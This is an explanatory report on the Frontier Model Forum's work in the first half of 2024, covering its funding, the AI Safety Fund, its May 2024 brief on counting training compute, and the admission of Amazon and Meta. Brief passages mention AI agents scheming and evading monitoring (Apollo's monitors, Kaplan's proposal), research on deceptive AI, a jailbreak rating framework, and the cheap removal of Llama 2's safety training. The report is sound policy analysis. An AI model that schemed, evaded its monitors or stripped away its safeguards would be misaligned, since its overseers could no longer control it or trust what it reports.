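# The Frontier Model Forum from January to June 2024: training compute, new members and the Seoul commitments

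## What the Forum was and what it did from January to June 2024

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an American non-profit through which large AI companies work together on the safety of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members' fees pay for it. Its publications are mostly short papers on safety practice, and it also supports outside research and talks to governments.

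The first half of 2024 was an early and rather thin period. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page has four entries for it:

- 8 February: the Forum joins the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that the American government had convened to work on testing AI.
- 1 April: the AI Safety Fund, a pot of research money from the Forum's founders and several philanthropists, starts its first round of grants.
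- 2 May: the Forum publishes an issue brief, its name for a short paper on a practice or definition that its members' experts share, about measuring the computation that goes into training a model.
- 20 May: Amazon and Meta become members.

All the entries are announcements except the May brief, which is technical work. The Forum published six more issue briefs between July and December. On 21 May, all six members signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, at a summit in Seoul.

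### Frontier models and other terms

A frontier AI model is, loosely, a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available. The Forum needs a stricter definition because a company must work with such models to become a member. The founders' first definition, in the joint announcement that Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, covered large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model.

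By September 2024 the Forum had a definition that works better. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A better model that a rival released six months ago does not yet count in the comparison, so a company somewhat behind the leader still qualifies. A model stops qualifying once a better one has been widely deployed for a year. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to bring in more companies that could contribute.

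A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards work. A company's safety framework is its published set of rules on which risks it tests for, what level of risk is too high, and what it does when a model reaches that level. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The US institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

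### Governance and money

The Frontier Model Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations rather than charities. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum states in *Our mission* that it does not. Consistent with this, the Forum ticked the box on its first tax return for organisations that do only minor in-house lobbying or none. It does put its views to officials openly, through comments filed with US agencies since September 2024 and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

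The Forum has three stated mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The founders' 2023 list also included supporting the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, but the Forum has since dropped that aim.

Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, became executive director in October 2023. He answers to a board to which each voting member company appoints one director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, who all work for member companies, most of them in policy or public-affairs jobs.

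The founders had also promised some outside influence through an advisory board, which the Forum seems never to have set up. In July 2023, and again that October, they said the Forum would establish a board with a range of backgrounds "over the coming months". In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page still included the promise in those words. By September, the Forum was saying in an older version of *Our mission* that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, "will" inform its work. The current version omits that sentence, and the annual report mentions no advisers.

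The Forum's tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, covers 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024. In that year the Forum received $2 million in dues and spent $1,026,420, including about $402,000 on pay, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. Meserole had no staff under him until March 2024, when the Forum hired its first employee. This is probably much of the reason its publications list is short. The Forum says its revenue grew to $3 million in fiscal 2025.

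The Forum also reported zero grants on the return. The AI Safety Fund's money did not pass through the Forum's accounts that year.

### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

NIST had laid out its plan for the consortium in a notice of 2 November 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). NIST wanted to build a "new measurement science" for AI, meaning reliable and widely usable ways to test whether a system is safe. The tasks included benchmarks for harmful capabilities, places to run tests, tools for authenticating digital content, and guidance on red-teaming, which means probing a system for harmful behaviour much as an attacker would. Many of these tasks came from President Biden's executive order on AI, issued three days earlier.

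To join the consortium, an organisation sent a letter of interest stating its intended role, expertise, and the products or data it would bring. NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Successful applicants then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, the standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. NIST expected them to contribute resources such as models, data, meeting space, and technical expertise in areas including psychometrics and economic analysis. More than 600 letters arrived by mid-January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

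The consortium opened on 8 February with more than 200 members, as the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. The Frontier Model Forum called itself a founding member in the title of *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, but with so many members this was not much of a distinction. The Forum wrote that it hoped to learn from and engage with others, and named no task for itself. It is also hard to see what the Forum could add that its six members could not, since they have the models and all now have their own seats in the consortium.

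The consortium lost its original purpose within about a year. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, NIST sent members a revised agreement that omitted the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", as Biometric Update reported in *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. NIST then renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. About a year later, on 29 May 2026, it renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, which now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups, on chemical and biological security, is a restart of an earlier group.

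The consortium had evidently been inactive for a long time. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* called the renaming the first news of the consortium "in some time", and NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". The Forum was still on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Members may now describe their participation only in fixed wording that NIST supplies, so the Forum could not publish its February 2024 post today.

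The Forum has reported no results from the consortium. It mentioned the consortium in August 2024 only to say that it had joined, and did not mention it in the 2025 annual report.

### The AI Safety Fund

The founders announced the AI Safety Fund together with Meserole's appointment on 25 October 2023, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The fund started with more than $10 million, over five times the Forum's dues for the year. The money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's announcements give only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from industry.

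Its purpose was to pay independent researchers to develop evaluations and red-teaming techniques for the most capable models. The grantees would be examining products of the companies that funded them, so it mattered who chose them. The founders gave that job to the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, with help from an advisory committee. The committee was to include independent experts and people with grant-making experience, but also experts from AI companies, so the selection process was not fully independent of the industry.

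The founders had said that a call for proposals would come "within the next few months". Instead, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* of 1 April 2024 announced a round for "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had approached. Everyone else could fill in a form to register interest. Invitation is a reasonable way to distribute money quickly when a field is small, though it leaves no public record of who else might have done the work. The first open call came at the end of the year and covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024) notified the university's researchers of it in December and gave a January deadline.

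The April announcement also limited the fund to research on deployed versions of models. The Forum gave no reason, but an obvious one is that outsiders can use a released product without a special arrangement with its maker. The drawback is that grantees study a model too late for a finding of danger to affect the company's decision to release it. This matters less for grants that produce a reusable test, because a company can run the test on its next model before release.

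The fund was due to name its grantees on its website in July 2024. In its progress update of 29 August, the Forum wrote of "completing an initial round" and, further down, said that the fund had "recently solicited an initial round of proposals". These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the fund had finished asking for proposals but not yet finished awarding money. On the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the next news item after April is an update on grantmaking from November 2024. If the names first appeared then, they were four months late.

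The first round eventually gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI. Two benchmarks that the fund supported were complete by June 2025, when the Forum described them in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, on the practical troubleshooting of virus experiments. It tests whether a model can help someone whose laboratory work has gone wrong, which is a better sign of danger than textbook knowledge. Safety teams, regulators and academics can get the questions. The other benchmark, from Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025 it was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would help an attacker.

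These are real products, and they are the best evidence that the April announcement led to something.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, of 11 December 2025, named 11 recipients of a second round of grants, worth more than $5 million in total and chosen from over 100 proposals. They included Apollo Research, for monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and the University of Toronto, for a study of how groups of AI agents use sanctions. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received money in both rounds. The two rounds total about $9.2 million of what the Forum now calls a $12 million fund.

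By then the fund had lost its independent administrator. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it was closing because of a financial crisis (the Forum dates the announcement to June), and the Forum took over the fund. A body whose directors are all appointed by companies now awards grants for research on those companies' models. The grantees do not seem to have been chosen for being uncritical of the companies. But the Forum has said little about how it chose them beyond "a rigorous review process", and it has not announced a new outside administrator.

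### Expert groups and the July briefs

Some of the Forum's work in this half-year did not lead to a dated publication. In the August update, the Forum described a standing group of biosafety experts from its members, a similar group of people who lead cyber threat modelling and evaluation, and meetings of the members' security specialists. It had also held workshops with outside biosecurity researchers, taken part in a hearing of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, and joined an OECD meeting on AI governance in June. The update doesn't give start dates for the groups, so some may have started after June. But the Forum listed working groups with its member firms in its tax return for the year to 30 June, so at least some of this work had begun by then.

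The first papers to draw on the experts came out on 31 July, a month after the period ended. *Foundational Security Practices* is a baseline account of how the companies protect their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is based on interviews and workshops with the members' safety experts. Most of these must have taken place in the spring or early summer.

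Its advice is sensible and quite general. Evaluators should consider measuring marginal risk, meaning how much more a system helps a would-be attacker than a web search does. They should word the same request in several ways, because small changes can greatly alter the answer. They should publish some test questions so that outside experts can judge the test, and keep the rest secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass it. They should also test both the model without safeguards and the finished system with them. Researchers on AI Safety Fund grants could rarely do both, because the fund paid only for work on deployed versions, and companies seldom release a frontier model without safeguards.

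## How the Forum said training compute should be counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. At full speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 10,000 of them would need almost four months.

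Governments took an interest in training compute because developers had mostly made better models by using more of it. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it, whereas they can find dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. If regulators set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, companies can therefore tell in advance whether a model will exceed it. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* argues that regulators should use thresholds only to pick out models that might be risky, and then rely on evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs.

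Two training compute thresholds mattered when the Forum published its brief on 2 May 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The EU AI Act, then awaiting final approval, set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

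President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The EU threshold is still law, and California has since put the 10^26 threshold into state law.

Neither the order nor the Act explained in detail how to count training compute. For a model near a threshold, the counting rules could determine whether its developer had legal duties. The Forum's members were among the companies most likely to have those duties, so the brief was partly advice from companies on how regulators should count those companies' compute.

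### Operations and how to add them up

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* sets out seven principles, one of which is that developers should count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers can train in 16-bit formats or in less precise 8-bit ones, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The Forum argues for equal counting because the number of operations is the main driver of capabilities. If regulators instead weighted each operation by its number of bits, a developer could halve its reported compute by changing format and still end up with much the same model. A drawback of equal counting is that two developers who rent the same chips for the same time can report totals that differ by a factor of two.

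The Forum also accepts two methods of calculating the total. A developer can enter details of the model and its training into a formula, or multiply the time its chips were in use by their peak speed. The Forum calls the formula more precise and "often preferable".

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the two can differ. Meta released it in July 2024 and published unusually full figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the model card. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

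The usual formula multiplies parameters by tokens by six. For each token, the model makes a prediction in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters, at a cost of about four more. This gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's model card gives about 30.8 million hours of H100 time. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds in an hour and by the chip's peak speed gives:

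(30.8 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The model is well below the American threshold of 10^26 by the formula and just above it by chip time. Both results are above the European threshold. The chip-time result is higher because chips never work at peak speed for a whole training run. They wait for data from memory or other chips, and they stand idle when something breaks. The ratio of the two results implies that Meta's chips averaged about 35% of their peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% utilisation during pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and interruptions probably explain most of the difference.

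The Forum addresses this problem by using chip time for screening. A company can make this rough calculation first to narrow down the list of models, then decide whether a more precise one is worthwhile. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, so a model whose chip-time figure is below the threshold is certainly below it, provided that the developer has recorded all the hours and used the right peak. A figure above the threshold only means that someone should apply the formula. But the Forum calls both methods valid without stating which one governs when they disagree, as they do here.

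### What to leave out

Three more principles limit what counts toward the total, and the least controversial concerns recomputation. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed, a technique called gradient checkpointing. The Forum would leave out these repeated operations because they save memory but don't make the model more capable.

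A developer that recomputes everything runs a second forward pass, so it performs about eight operations per parameter and token, a third more than the six in the formula. With full recomputation, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 5.1 × 10^25 operations but still counted as 3.8 × 10^25. A model whose training took 1.3 × 10^26 operations in this way would count as slightly under 10^26. The Forum's reasoning is still sound, since the same model trained on chips with more memory would be no less capable. But chip time includes recomputation, because the chips are busy while they do it. A developer can therefore exclude recomputation only by using the formula or by correcting the chip-time figure.

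Discarded versions and branches are a harder case. Developers try many variations of a model and abandon most of them. The Forum would leave the abandoned ones out of the count because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". Suppose that a company trains ten trial versions with 10^25 operations each, and then a final model with 9 × 10^25. It would use 1.9 × 10^26 operations in total but report only the 9 × 10^25 for the final model, which is just under the American threshold.

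Leaving the trials out seems better than counting them, even though the company surely learned from them how to train the final model. The Forum more or less concedes this by using the word "explicitly". A total that included every experiment would measure a company's research budget, so a mediocre model from a company that experiments a lot would look more dangerous than an excellent one from a company that got it right at the first attempt.

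The Forum counts parts as one model only if the developer has trained them together, at least partly. If a company combines two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and trains the result with another 10^25, it should report 1.3 × 10^26. If it runs the same two models side by side, it should report 6 × 10^25 for each. The Forum's example of this second case is a chat model with a separate safety filter. Adding up their compute would be odd, because a company would move closer to the threshold by attaching a better filter. The rule fits less well when separate models divide up a hard task, since the system may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

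### Approximations and variants

Under another principle, a developer may ignore small items if together they change the total by less than 5%. The Forum's examples include the steps that convert tokens into numbers and, in models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the small networks that route each token to part of the model. The formula with the factor of six already makes simplifications of this kind. The tolerance is reasonable, because a 5% error doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous, and it matters only to a developer whose total is almost exactly at a compute threshold.

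The last principle is about reporting variants of the same pretrained model. A developer may make many of these by training the model further in different ways. If several exceed a threshold, the Forum proposes that the developer report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and yield little additional information.

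This gives developers a lot of discretion, because "best" may mean the highest score on public or private benchmarks, or simply the developer's overall judgement. The best variant by such a measure may not be the most dangerous. A version with further training in virology, or one with weaker safeguards, could do worse on general benchmarks and still be the one a regulator would most want to know about. The Forum allows extra reports on variants "of interest for other reasons", but lets the developer decide whether to make them.

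### The problem of teacher models

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) objected in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that exclusions like the Forum's let developers leave out much of the work behind a model. They were most concerned about omitting the training of a "teacher", a large model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller "student". This technique, called distillation, can give the student a good part of the teacher's ability with far less compute than it would otherwise need.

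The Forum's brief did not mention distillation. Its rule about joint training is most naturally read as treating the teacher and student as separate models and excluding the teacher's compute from the student's count. But the Forum's argument for ignoring discarded branches does not apply to distillation, because the teacher's information ends up in the student.

A made-up example gives an idea of the amounts. A teacher with a trillion parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, takes 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The company then has it write 10 trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per parameter and token, since writing needs only forward passes. It trains a student of 100 billion parameters on that text. The student's total depends on what one includes:

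| What the student's total includes | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 6 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds |
| Also the teacher's writing of the text | 2.6 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.4 × 10^26 | Above both thresholds |

The student's total rises about fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, although the student model is the same in every row. By comparison, full recomputation changes the number of operations by a third.

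There is a decent case for leaving out the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher in this example is over both thresholds, so its developer already has to deal with the regulator. If its compute counted toward every student's total, even a tiny student that runs on a phone and can do very little would be over both thresholds. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may also have no way of knowing how much compute the teacher's training took.

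However, a regulator that sees only 6 × 10^24 will underestimate the student model. Counting the compute the teacher used to write the text, as in the middle row, looks like the best compromise, because that work is done specifically for the student and a developer that runs its own teacher will have records of it.

### Official rules since the brief

European law comes close to that compromise. The preamble to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation (using a model to write training text) in the total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. The European Commission kept to this in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, so the student in the example would be above the European threshold. The Commission also accepts both of the Forum's methods, but a developer that uses chip time must multiply it by the chips' average utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the chip-time figure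 for Llama 3.1 405B falls from 1.1 × 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^25, fairly close to the formula's result. The Commission allows an overall error of 30%, while the Forum allows 5% but applies that limit only to deliberate omissions.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Like the Forum, it does not distinguish operations by precision. A developer must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training in which a model gets rewards for good answers) or other material modifications. The statute does not mention recomputation, abandoned branches, synthetic data or teachers. Training a new student from scratch is not clearly a modification of an earlier model, so the student in the example would probably count as 6 × 10^24 operations.

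The explicit mention of reinforcement learning fills a gap in the brief, which has no principle about training after the initial run. The gap hardly mattered in early 2024. Pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* by the research group Epoch AI. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. Epoch AI argues that these methods can use a lot of compute and improve models considerably, and that rules often don't account for them.

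### Compute as a guide to capability in 2026

Until recently, the main worry about fixed thresholds was that too many models would cross them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The latest evidence suggests that too few models will cross, at least for the higher threshold of 10^26.

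On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Each of those models used at most about 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024 that is now far behind. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods and data.

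Kaplan published other figures that support this, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored 137, while o3, which had much more training in reasoning, scored 149. The comparisons are rough because Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions. They also concern only pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a count of all training compute would capture part of what pretraining loss misses.

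*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the initial run. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic counted synthetic data or the training of any teacher models. If it followed the Forum's principles, it left out the teachers, and some of the apparent efficiency could be compute that went into other models. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10^26.

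Nesov, who follows these matters closely, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for its Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them used fewer than 10^26. The earlier guess was apparently at least three times too high for those models. Outsiders could check the figure for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the inputs to the calculation. For most leading models, they can rely only on what the developer says.

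The compute count affects a developer's duties under California's law. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents that involve one. For models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, the California Legislature only encouraged incident reports. A company that has trained a model above the threshold remains a "frontier developer", with general duties, but it can release a leading model below the threshold without the transparency report.

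The California Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, under the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The governor's office has also proposed state standards that all AI companies would have to follow, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger (2026)*. Such standards would depend less on where a compute threshold is set.

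In its May 2024 brief, the Forum conceded that thresholds based more directly on capabilities would be preferable. It accepted compute as a stand-in until those thresholds matured, and suggested using it as one of several triggers for testing a model directly. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, which mark the point where a model's possible risks call for closer inspection. Kaplan now proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI systems.

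Capability tests would have identified the Claude models that a threshold of 10^26 misses, but they are slower, easier to dispute and require a trained model. California's reviewers have to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold gives developers good advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify whether a model meets it, as the guesses about Opus show.

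## How Amazon and Meta were admitted

On 20 May 2024, 18 days after publishing its compute brief, the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining the four founders as its first new members. It said that the two companies, like every member, had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models" and had a record of building safety measures into development. The announcement included none of the evidence that the two companies had supplied.

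The accompanying statements were fairly bland. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said it wanted the most advanced systems to be as safe as possible. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, said Amazon would help advance the science, standards and best practices of AI safety. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said Meta had long been committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem".

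The word "open" was important because Meta released its best models with open weights, meaning that it published their learned parameters for anyone to download, run and change. Google and Microsoft had done this only with small models.

### The membership criteria

The founders had set three conditions for membership in their joint announcement of July 2023, which Google published. A member had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page had a fuller version by September 2024. That version is consistent with the May announcement, but the wording may have changed since the admissions four months earlier.

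| What a member must do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Mostly, from its products and their test scores |
| Publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them | Yes |
| Prove that it reviews the safety of models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review may delay or suspend deployment | Rarely, because the evidence goes to the Forum |
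| Prove that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society | Partly, where grants or results are public |
| Commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and funding it for at least three years | Hardly, because the Forum reports only its total dues |

The Forum had loosened the first condition since 2023, when the founders asked members to both develop and deploy frontier models. By May 2024, a company could qualify by working to build one or by deploying one that someone else had built.

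The Forum has not said who decides on applications. It was probably the board, which at the time would have represented only the four founders. The founders competed with both applicants, and Amazon had completed a $4 billion investment in one of them, Anthropic, two months earlier. The Forum had no advisory board to give a second opinion. It does not announce refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria have ever kept a company out.

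### Amazon's qualifications

In May 2024 Amazon's own language models, the Titan family, were well behind the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The press had reported that Amazon was developing a much larger model, code-named Olympus, but customers could not use it. Amazon had a better case for membership as a deployer, because customers of Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, could use Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model.

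Amazon would therefore have struggled to meet the 2023 condition, but it easily met the later one. The change is defensible because a cloud company that runs a frontier model for many businesses has relevant experience to share from protecting the weights against theft and watching for misuse. Still, Amazon qualified mainly because of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was already a member.

Amazon's position has changed little. Peter DeSantis, who leads its AI work, conceded in June 2026 that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding tasks, as The Next Web reported in *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He hoped to close the gap within a year. By the time he spoke, Amazon was investing $33 billion in Anthropic.

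Amazon had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. That autumn it published an account of its safety policies, when the British government asked leading developers for one before the Bletchley Park summit. It also issued "service cards" for Titan that described the models' intended uses and limits. These documents are enough for the second criterion, which doesn't require the guidelines to be demanding. Amazon had no well-known example of a safety review that had delayed a model.

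### Meta's qualifications

Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether the larger version was a frontier model depends on the benchmark. Under the Forum's later 12-month definition, the obvious comparison was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Llama 3 70B scored 82% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86% for the original GPT-4. But on HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 82% against GPT-4's 67%.

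This makes Llama 3 a borderline case, but Meta did not need to rely on it. Meta was already training the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, so it was clearly building toward a frontier model, and it had the chips and staff to finish one.

Meta had made the same White House commitments as Amazon and had also published its policies before the Bletchley Park summit. Its *Responsible Use Guide* advised developers on how to test and filter products built on Llama. The guide is useful, but it leaves much of the safety work to people Meta does not supervise. The Llama 3 model card was more relevant to severe risks. In it, Meta said that outside experts had tested whether the model gave more help with chemical, biological and similar weapons than a web search would, but it gave no detailed results.

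Meta had a strong case that it supported outside research, because anyone could study its models without asking permission. It had also let visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference attack one of them in August 2023. Meta has since fallen behind some other developers on government testing. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for review, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs.

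There was even some public evidence that Meta would delay a model. In its Llama 2 paper of July 2023, Meta said it was holding back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. It released the more capable 70-billion version immediately, so the delay had more to do with its testing schedule than with a dangerous result. Still, most developers had given less evidence that they would delay a model.

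Outsiders still find this criterion hard to check. The Frontier Model Forum noted in its series of technical reports that every member has since published a safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

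### Open weights and the power to suspend a model

The third criterion depends on a company being able to suspend a model after releasing it. A developer might discover, three months after release, that its model can help someone make a dangerous virus. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, block certain users or add a filter. If the weights are public, the developer can delete its own download page, but other people will still have their copies.

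In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from open weights. In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. A developer therefore has to decide whether to release open weights based on what the model can do without its safeguards. It also has to leave some margin for the improvements other people will make later by training the model further or connecting it to better tools.

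The Forum's criteria do not mention any of this. They treat open and closed models alike, and a company that publishes weights can meet them if its reviews have the power to delay a release. But in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned that when a developer copies a stronger model's abilities through unauthorised distillation and releases the result openly, attackers can use those abilities without worrying about safeguards. He was largely concerned with foreign rivals. The same reasoning applies to a Llama model after someone has removed its safety training, although Llama at least starts out with some.

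Meta regards openness as a way to make AI safer. Clegg linked it to transparency and accountability in the May statement, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a fuller case that July in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that more people can examine an open model, so they will find and fix more of its faults. He also argued that if everyone has access to similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. In his view, keeping weights secret would do little to stop hostile states, which are good at stealing them, so a closed approach would leave a few companies and America's adversaries with the best models while everyone else went without.

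The argument is strongest for accidental harm. Researchers without access to a leading company's systems have learned a lot from Llama, and a business that wants a reliable model has good reason to install the corrected version. The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker will keep the old version. The point about well-resourced defenders also depends on the threat. They can sometimes fix software within hours of finding a flaw, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

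None of this shows that releasing Llama 3 was dangerous. The model was probably too weak to add much to the help already available from other sources. The difficulty grows as models become more capable, and the membership criteria do not set a capability level at which a member should stop publishing weights.

### Reactions to Meta's absence and entry

When the founders announced the Forum without Meta in 2023, some people worried about catastrophic risks from AI were pleased. They thought Meta did not take those risks seriously, and inferred that the Forum required some restraint that Meta would not accept. One of them reasoned that if Meta had joined without changing its approach, the Forum would have looked like a publicity exercise.

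Ten months later Meta joined, and it went on publishing weights. This was not strong evidence that the Forum had lowered its standards, because Meta's earlier absence had been weak evidence that they were high. The founders had never made closed weights a condition of membership, and outsiders did not know whether Meta had applied in 2023 or been invited.

In *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*, MediaPost noted complaints that the Forum's goals lacked specifics, and added that its commitments sidestepped stricter rules proposed in Congress.

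There was a good practical case for admitting Meta. Excluding it would not have stopped it from releasing models. As a member, Meta can send its specialists to the Forum's workshops and hear what other developers have found. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* also describes an agreement among members, in place since March 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Hearing about a danger before its next release is especially useful to a company that cannot recall its models. The drawback is that the public learns less about a company from its membership than some observers had hoped.

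### Membership since 2024

No company has joined since Amazon and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum lists no other admission among its publications up to July 2026, and Meserole named the same six members in June 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which announced the Forum's system for rating techniques for getting past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), quoted executives from every member except Meta. Ferreira (2026) covered the release on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The missing quotation is weak evidence that Meta has left, and there is no other sign that it has. If the three-year commitments began on admission, Meta and Amazon are due to keep paying until May 2027.

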